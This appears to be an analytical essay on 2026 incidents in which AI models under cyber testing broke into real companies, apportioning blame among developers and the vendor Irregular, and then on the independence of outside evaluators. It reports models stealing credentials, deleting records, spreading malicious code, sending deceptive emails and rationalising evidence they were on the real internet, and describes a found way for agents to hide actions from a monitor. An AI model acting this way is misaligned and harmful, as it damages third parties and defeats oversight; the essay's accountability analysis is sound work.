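| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outside machine and viewed one person's details | No, but it had first tried to abandon the task |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials, reached a live database with several hundred rows and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | No |
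| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

The January run began to go wrong when Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It tried eight times to leave the task, failed, and then looked for other ways to finish.

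The other developers have published less. OpenAI reported that a model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then used credentials it had found to operate the site. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into a company that shared the fictional target's name. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. One had the fictional company's name, and Gemini got into the others with publicly available credentials it had found, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google said Gemini stopped in each case once it realised it had reached a real company.

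### From discovery to disclosure

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its internal tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its past cyber evaluations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
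| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations, but cannot reach one of them |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| End of July | Irregular notifies Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 6 August | Meta discloses its incident |
| Later in August | Irregular publishes its account; Anthropic finds the January incident |
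| 31 August | Anthropic publishes rules for outside evaluators |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

Press reports give a different impression of who found the problem. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular told the developers in late July, suggesting that Irregular found it. Anthropic says it told Irregular about the problem. These accounts can both be true, because Irregular says it contained the problem after working on it with one of its customers. Most likely Anthropic told Irregular, which then told the other developers, beginning with OpenAI two days later. Anthropic's reviewers therefore deserve the credit for the discovery, and OpenAI deserves a little for the disclosure that prompted them to look.

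The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts. Its staff found them in August, about seven months after the January incident, and only because they were assembling material for METR's planned review of the incidents. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

Google knew about the incidents by the end of July but said nothing in public for about seven weeks. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think they required public disclosure. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended. If the model did stop each time, that is a fair defence of the model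 but a poor one of Google's silence, because the network was just as open whether or not the model stopped, and other developers and evaluators could have learned from that. Google did make sure the three companies knew, and it says it notified the authorities. Anthropic's July post and OpenAI's August post do not mention notifying the authorities.

### Which organisation did which step

The companies' accounts settle about half of the attribution.

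| Step | Organisation | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Test without the safeguards that released models have | Anthropic and OpenAI, each for its own models | Whether Meta and Google did the same |
| Tell the model that it had no internet access | Anthropic, in its own tests | Who wrote this for the other developers |
| Set limits on where the model could look | Nobody, in Anthropic's tests | Whether the other developers' prompts set any |
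| Choose and check the fictional company's name | Irregular | Whether the real domain already existed |
| Set up the network | Irregular, which built the environment | What setting each developer had asked for, and who left access on |
| Confirm that the network was closed | Apparently nobody | Whose duty it was |
| Review transcripts and network logs | Anthropic and Irregular, both incompletely | How they had divided the work |
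| Train the model to leave real systems alone | Each developer | How far training explains the other developers' incidents |

It isn't clear who ran the tests. OpenAI says Irregular was running its tests. Anthropic, describing its outside partners in general, says they create evaluations and "assist in running" some of them.

The network setting mattered most. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, but neither company has said what the misunderstanding was. Irregular may have offered a test with internet access and Anthropic failed to notice, or Anthropic may have ordered an isolated test and Irregular left the connection open. The second seems more likely, because OpenAI's models were also told they had no internet access, and Irregular calls the access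 unintentional. Several developers are unlikely to have misread the same supplier in the same way unless Irregular described the test unclearly, in which case it would still bear much of the blame.

Anthropic's prompt made the open connection more dangerous. It described everything as a simulation, so a real website could look like part of the exercise, and it did not specify which systems were off limits. In July Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but its later experiments support this only in part. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and it stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900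 actions, so a limit that appeared only in the opening prompt might have had much less effect.

The decision to switch off safeguards is easier to defend. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes that developers do this to measure what a model can do. Anthropic found that the safeguards on a released model would have prevented the three incidents it studied closely, so switching them off was one of the causes by Thompson's test. But it was a sensible choice if somebody checked that the network was closed. Wrong network settings are common enough that both companies should have expected them eventually.

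Anthropic alone was responsible for training its models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it withdrew much of that assessment, because Mythos 5 had explained away plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. The company also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that reward a model for respecting boundaries and accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. If so, Anthropic bears part of the responsibility for the worst incident because of a choice about safety-relevant training that did not involve Irregular.

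### How the developers described the fault

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta said Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had incorrectly allowed the model to reach the internet. The same article says the model was working in "an internal test environment". If that means an environment inside Meta, Meta could have checked the connection itself, and its account leaves out its own part in the mistake.

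OpenAI described a misconfiguration in the testing environment but did not say who had made it. It also promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it considers requests for internet access, and what monitoring it expects. Those are the customer's jobs, so OpenAI conceded more in making this promise than in describing the misconfiguration.

Anthropic used the most generous wording, writing in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The "as if" implies that Anthropic didn't think the responsibility was entirely its own, and it had just written that many factors contributed. In the terms used here, Anthropic accepted accountability for correcting the problem but did not admit liability for the damage. That position is reasonable and more useful to everyone than an argument with Irregular would have been.

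A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stated that the company's internal security posture was "not a contributing factor" to the July incidents. This is true in the narrow sense that the models didn't break out of Anthropic's own systems, but it is misleading on its own, because the same post calls the incidents a failure of operational security. The post also admits that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its work on monitoring had missed outside evaluations "above all".

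### Irregular's account and its critics

Of the companies, only Irregular could explain the connection directly, but its *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives much more space to the name. Irregular's engineers chose a fictional company name that matched a real domain. They normally check for this, but the domain was not widely known and they missed it, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight". The model's instructions included both the name and the target's internal addresses. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real domain.

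Anthropic says that the prompts set no limits, while Irregular says that the models had directions to the correct target. Both can be true, since directing a model to one target doesn't forbid it from accessing others.

Irregular also explains why it didn't notice the incidents. Cyber tests are full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms constantly. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Customers typically expect results within about 48 to 72 hours, and one of Anthropic's runs could take 34 hours, so Irregular may have had little time to review a run before delivering the results. Irregular doesn't say who set those deadlines, but if the developers did, they share the blame for hurried checking.

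The rarity of break-ins is a weaker excuse, because anyone who orders enough runs should expect some. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, which fits Irregular's figure. At that rate, an order of 50,000 runs should lead to about two break-ins.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec says that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before it sold testing services. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: its check failed, the domain was too obscure to find, and new domains can appear after a test is built. Irregular proposes to recheck names before every run, which would mainly help if the third explanation is correct. Woodward also notes that Irregular's postmortem does not include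 dates, name the people responsible for the corrections, or give outsiders a way to verify them.

These criticisms are mostly fair, with one possible exception. The Record reported that Irregular did not say whether the affected third parties had been told, but Irregular now states in the post that it ensured they were. Either the article is mistaken or Irregular added the statement later.

Irregular's silence about Google is harder to excuse. On 7 August it declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), although it had notified Google about a week earlier. Irregular then explained in its post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment until 18 September. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, which would explain why it didn't name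 the company, but it could still have said that another customer was involved.

### One incident or many

Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, and are "not materially separate incidents". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. A wrong setting shared by several scenarios would explain both the common cause and the different targets, but Irregular has not described the issue that way.

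The total depends on what one counts.

| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Underlying issue, by Irregular's account | 1 |
| Developers whose models broke in somewhere | 4 |
| Real organisations whose systems a model entered | Probably 6, at most 9 |
| Runs with a break-in | At least 10, including Anthropic's 7 |

The figure for organisations is an estimate from the published reports. Anthropic's incidents involved four organisations, Google's three, and OpenAI's and Meta's one each, for a total of nine. But all four developers had an incident involving a matching name, and Irregular says that different models attacked the same domain. If those four cases concern one company, the total is six. Outsiders can't check this because nobody has named the victims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that an Anthropic spokesperson declined to identify them. The estimate also leaves out most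 of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package, because the model then entered only one of those companies' databases.

Incident databases have no standard way to handle a supplier's mistake. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, treats a new event as a variant of an old one if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. Claude and Gemini are different systems, so this affair would count as at least four incidents under that rule. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events that leads to harm. Someone using that definition could reasonably record the whole affair as one incident.

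Four separate entries make it look as if four developers independently lost control of their models. A single entry shows Irregular's mistake but hides the difference between Opus 4.7, which continued after it recognised a real company, and Gemini, which reportedly stopped. A better record would list each break-in separately, with its model and victim, and link them all to one entry for the common cause. Woodward makes much the same distinction when he says that a shared root cause is not a single incident.

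### When internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident that month, but it had connected the models to the internet on purpose, so that they would find their own tools as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI's account, the institute's prompt told the models which simulated networks they could attack and which of several named systems were out of bounds. But the institute didn't explain how they could use the open internet, which it considers a possible cause of the incident. The institute had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards.

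The evaluation started on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. They found 19 events in which a model had gone beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the same tests. Martin reports that the model invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. A spokesperson for the institute told The Record that the institute had investigated, found no harm, and notified the people and platforms affected.

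The institute is responsible for allowing internet access and for the gap in the instructions. It also deserves credit for catching the activity within three days, whereas Irregular and its customers took months. The Record notes that the institute gave the number of incidents, named the models, published the detection times and committed to an independent review, and Irregular's post has nothing comparable.

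The comparison also weakens the argument that Irregular's setup explains everything. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in environments built by two unrelated organisations, and in one of them nobody had told it that it had no internet access. This suggests that Anthropic's training contributed, whereas Constantin describes the Irregular case as mainly a problem of supplier management. The comparison doesn't prove that Mythos 5 is worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of runs each model had.

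In one of the 19 events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's model had left exposed. Neither developer could have fully explained the event from its own model's transcripts, but the institute could because it had both sets.

### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them once it had new rules in place. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules, and says it follows them internally too.

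By default, the test must run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. Before the runs, the evaluator should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. Every prompt must state what is in and out of scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a statement of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". During the runs, a monitor that has been given the scope must alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes beyond it. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.

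The rules address most of what went wrong. Checking the network would probably have prevented all four incidents. Checking that the task has a solution would have helped in some of the runs where Claude couldn't reach its intended target, though not in January, when the model itself broke the target. The ban on false reassurance corrects Anthropic's own prompt as much as it corrects anything Irregular did.

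The rules resemble a transfer record because they turn "keep the test safe" into duties that somebody can check. But the published version doesn't specify who writes the prompt, which matters because Anthropic wrote it in these tests. It doesn't require anyone to check fictional names, although Irregular has promised to do that. It also sets no deadline for telling victims or other developers about an accident, and doesn't specify who pays for the damage. An evaluator that accepts these rules takes on a good deal of work, and the post doesn't mention a higher fee for it.

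### Reviews and legal claims

METR agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents independently but seems not to have published any findings by early November. Two of its other publications could be mistaken for those findings. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own risk report. METR's report of 5 November is about the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from the hacking investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. METR (2026) has also scanned its own evaluations and said in August that it had no evidence of models attacking third parties in them.

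None of the published accounts reports that a victim has announced a lawsuit. In early August, Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's questions about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. The Record later reported that it was unclear whether any regulator or police force was investigating.

A victim's criminal complaint does not always oblige prosecutors to investigate, because American prosecutors can choose which cases to pursue. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, overstated the rule when he told SC Media that they must. Computer misuse laws also usually require that the person knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at Irregular or the developers seems to have known at the time.

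A civil claim for carelessness looks more promising. A victim could argue that Anthropic was itself careless because it told the model that there was no internet, set no limits and reviewed only a sample of transcripts. This argument would not require showing that Anthropic is liable for Irregular's mistakes. The victim could also sue Irregular over the connection and the missed logs. Proving a loss may be harder, because the known damage is copied data, stolen credentials, deleted records and time spent on repairs, none of which is clearly physical harm.

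### What each view concludes, and what would settle it

If developers answer for everything done in their name, each of the four owes its model's victims an explanation and compensation, whatever Irregular did. This rule is the simplest for the victims, who chose neither the developer nor Irregular and, in at least two cases, hadn't noticed the break-in. It also makes Google's silence look bad, since an organisation that answers for a failure can hardly decide that the public needn't hear of it. But four separate answers left the common cause obscure, because Anthropic knew about Claude but only Irregular knew about all of its customers. This matches the earlier hypothetical case in which one supplier repeats a mistake for four developers. Fortunately, Irregular warned the others within days of hearing from Anthropic.

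If each organisation answers for its own steps, Irregular answers for the name, the network and its logs, and Anthropic answers for its prompt, its transcript review and the training of Mythos 5. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* similarly describes the developers as supplying the models and the outside environments as supplying the boundaries. This division fits the evidence best as an account of who should explain and correct what, but it doesn't settle who was responsible for the most important step, checking that the network was closed. Under the drug-trial rule, that check would have stayed with the developer unless the parties had listed it as transferred.

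None of the companies has published its contract, so outsiders can't tell who would be responsible under the contract view. The contracts may well determine whether Anthropic can recover its costs from Irregular, or whether Irregular was free to mention Google, but they can't take away the victims' claims.

On the published evidence, Irregular bears primary responsibility for the open connection, and Anthropic is responsible for having no other safeguard in place. The other three developers' responsibility is less clear because they have disclosed less about their prompts and checks.

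A few documents could change that judgement. The most important is the written description of the test that Irregular gave each developer. If Irregular promised a sealed network in it, Irregular bears more of the blame. If Irregular disclosed that internet access was on, Anthropic wrote a false prompt despite having the correct information in its files. The history of the network settings would show who opened the connection and when, and the statement of work would show whether anyone had accepted the duty to check it. The registration date of the matching domain would show which of Irregular's three explanations is right. METR may see Anthropic's copies of some of these documents, because Anthropic's employees have permission to share confidential information with it, but Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention access to Irregular's files.

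## Whose finding an evaluation is when the developer controls access or publication

METR can see Anthropic's internal files only because Anthropic lets it. Most outside evaluators depend on a developer's permission in the same way, and developers benefit from the evaluators' reputations. If a developer's system card states that an outside evaluator tested the model and found little danger, readers will trust that more than the developer's word alone. That extra trust is justified only if the evaluator was free to publish a finding the developer disliked.

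### Five conditions

How much an evaluator's name adds to a finding's credibility depends first on who pays the evaluator, since one that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. It also depends on who chooses the questions. An honest test of whether a model can break into an office network may reveal nothing about whether it can break into a power station. The other factors are how much access the evaluator has, which limits what it can discover, who interprets the runs, and publication control, which is the developer's right to review, redact or block what the evaluator publishes.

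An evaluator can do well on some of these conditions and badly on others. If D pays E well but doesn't interfere, E's finding may be worth more than one from an unpaid evaluator who saw only the documents D selected. After the cyber test, D's system card could fairly say that E measured a 1.5% success rate using D's prompt, though this sounds less impressive than "E tested the model".

A published report can still be good evidence even if D could have vetoed it, provided that readers know how many reports there were. Suppose a fifth of models like D's are dangerous, and E's test gives a reassuring result for 20% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones. A reader who sees a reassuring report should lower the chance of danger from 20% to about 5%. D's power to block a worse report doesn't change that, because E would have written this one anyway. Now suppose D hired three evaluators with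 equally good tests and independent errors, and published one reassuring report if it got any. A dangerous model would get at least one with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so the reader should put the chance of danger at about 11%. A reader who knows of only one evaluator can't make that correction.

### A veto that Anthropic didn't use

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports on varying terms. On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the part of the August report on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

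The conclusions are therefore METR's, but they concern Anthropic's written argument. If Anthropic had left an experiment with awkward results out of its internal report, METR would probably not have noticed. A system card could cite this review as a check on Anthropic's reasoning, but not as a test of the model.

Readers also have only METR's statement that the veto did no harm, and the veto covered the document that contains this statement. The statement deserves considerable trust, since METR's reputation would suffer badly if somebody leaked a different account. But readers can't tell from it whether the reviewers softened their wording because they knew who would see the draft.

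METR had handled that problem better in the spring. When it reviewed the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, which anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report. An appendix sets out the differences, and METR recommends the original. The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, is also critical, because METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. This is decent evidence that Anthropic allows criticism to be published, though readers can't tell how many criticisms an evaluator never wrote down.

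METR had access to Anthropic's unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), because Anthropic supplied it. METR could therefore assess the argument and, unlike ordinary readers, the material Anthropic had removed from the public version.

### The OpenAI pilot

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes tighter terms at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises.

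METR and Redwood found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor, and a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its security restrictions and use all of its user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report on this, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had.

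That last term is the worst of them because it keeps readers from knowing whether the company removed anything, and so whether to discount what remains. METR had obtained better terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the danger of AI agents slipping out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets. METR and Redwood said they expect more transparency next time.

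The pilot also shows how one announcement can mix evaluators' findings with the developer's own claims. METR and Redwood established that the flaws existed. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. If OpenAI wrote that outside experts had tested its monitoring and that the flaws were now fixed, it would be using METR's name to support the first claim and, misleadingly, the second.

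### A public conclusion with private evidence

METR's November reports on Anthropic raise a harder problem, because METR could publish its conclusions but few of its reasons. Scripps News reports that Anthropic provided internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI's help with the research was the main reason. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

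In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low catastrophic risk as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended significantly on it.

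uncutnews.ch, otherwise a weak source, reproduces METR's statement about the main report in a German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR supplied a table of what it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the redactions also covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss, because judging whether the acceleration will continue requires knowing what might slow it down.

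Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a fair argument, since helping developers go faster would make METR's own worry worse. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's business. An outsider can't tell which reason justified which redaction, though someone with access to both the redacted and unredacted versions, such as a regulator, could.

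The estimate is still METR's, since METR interpreted the data and publicly disagreed with its host. But readers have to take it as expert opinion, because some of the steps behind it are hidden. Those steps matter because the range is wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Another developer could honestly write that METR concluded the rate of progress had doubled, but should hesitate to write that METR showed it.

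### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic set out its policy on outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, in the middle of METR's research. Anthropic keeps some safety information secret because it would help malicious people or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and asks them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

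CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, describes the tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge that publicly | None named |
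| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limits of its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

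Only days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the terms seem to have changed considerably during negotiations. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says in its headline that the company will not be able to silence them. That is true of METR's verdict, but the November reports, which METR produced under a separate agreement, show how much evidence a company can remove while leaving the verdict intact.

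The first tier is easier to defend for SecureBio than it would be for most evaluators, because SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where a careless paragraph could help someone build one. But a right to redact dangerous details would prevent that. A right to withhold approval also lets the developer block a sentence such as "we think the safeguards are inadequate", which would not help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

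METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but the third could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR might then have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in the trade magazine Global Security Mag, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and six people cannot audit a company like this one. A more basic difference is that bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

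### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another post by thezvi, goes through the terms, which are unusually specific about who may ask what.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

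The attestation rule reasonably guards against mistakes, since an engineer may misremember something in an informal conversation. It also gives OpenAI control over candid remarks by people who were there, which are the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it. The right to report a refusal partly makes up for this, because readers would learn something from a report that listed nine refused attestations, even if it contained none of the nine facts.

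The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's work may be excellent, but the arrangement looks like ordinary contracting, and OpenAI should not count it as outside scrutiny.

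None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, and critics consider these terms a retreat from that promise. One critic, Mikita Balesni, had recently left OpenAI and recalls auditors haggling over small improvements in access and scope. An evaluator can't be blamed for not asking a question that the developer ruled out, but it should list the question in its report, as Apollo's agreement allows.

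### Payment in money and payment in tokens

METR avoids the most familiar conflict of interest, which is being paid by the developer it evaluates. According to METR, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. Donations fund it, so no single developer could bankrupt it by cancelling a contract. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million over six months of 2026.

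The free tokens are harder to classify because METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens that E uses to test D's model are like the sample a manufacturer sends to a laboratory, and give E no financial benefit. But if D also gives E $150,000 worth of tokens for E's own projects, and E would otherwise have bought them, D has in effect given E $150,000.

Evaluators depend on developers more for access than for tokens. METR could buy its own tokens, but it can see Anthropic's training data only if Anthropic allows it. An evaluator whose reputation depends on deep access could lose much of its value if two or three developers stopped inviting it. METR's confidentiality rules make invitations more likely, but they may also hide some of this dependence from readers. METR (2026) sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with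 developers, into six levels, from public to closely restricted within METR.

Commercial evaluators have both problems. In September Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting company. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, which is small compared with Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, so the fee alone is unlikely to make Accenture obedient. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and has a business group devoted to Anthropic's models, so a damning report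 on Claude would complicate its own sales.

Anthropic said that outside evaluators don't reduce its accountability for the safety of its models, though Accenture would still be accountable for its own findings.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerned a test of mathematical ability, not of danger. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, when leading models solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

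That same day Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

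Epoch later published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to another 50 to check for unfair advantage. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. The gap between this score and the one announced in December doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different from the one announced, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing power per problem, and the two tests used different selections of problems.

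Epoch deserved credit for the questions, which were good, but the 25% score was OpenAI's finding because OpenAI ran the test on its own model and interpreted the result. Many readers still took the score as a nearly independent measurement because the benchmark carried an independent institute's name. The secrecy did more damage than the funding. If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement in November, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have waited for Epoch's own test before believing the number.

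### Standards and laws on independence

Evaluators have begun to write down the conditions they need. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessments be published promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared minimum helps evaluators most when they negotiate with developers. If only E insists on disclosing redactions, D can hire a less strict evaluator, but that becomes difficult once every reputable evaluator does too.

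In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders check company accounts and food supply chains more rigorously than they check AI. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the developer were trying to deceive the auditor. System cards would be considerably better if they used these levels, because readers could tell from "audited at level 1", but not from "externally tested", that the auditor took a good deal on trust.

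Financial auditing shows how the law can protect an evaluator's independence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and requires the lead partner to rotate off the account after five years. The company still pays the auditor, but a committee of its independent directors does the hiring, so the managers whose figures are being audited can't simply choose someone they're friendly with. Accenture's position at Anthropic would look odd under those rules.

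State bills such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 address AI auditing. The 2025 version of the California bill would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, restrict their conflicts of interest, and let people report an auditor's misconduct. A public register would help developers avoid bad auditors, but it would do less to stop them from choosing agreeable ones. That would take a rule on who chooses the auditor.

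### Better tests or friendlier ones

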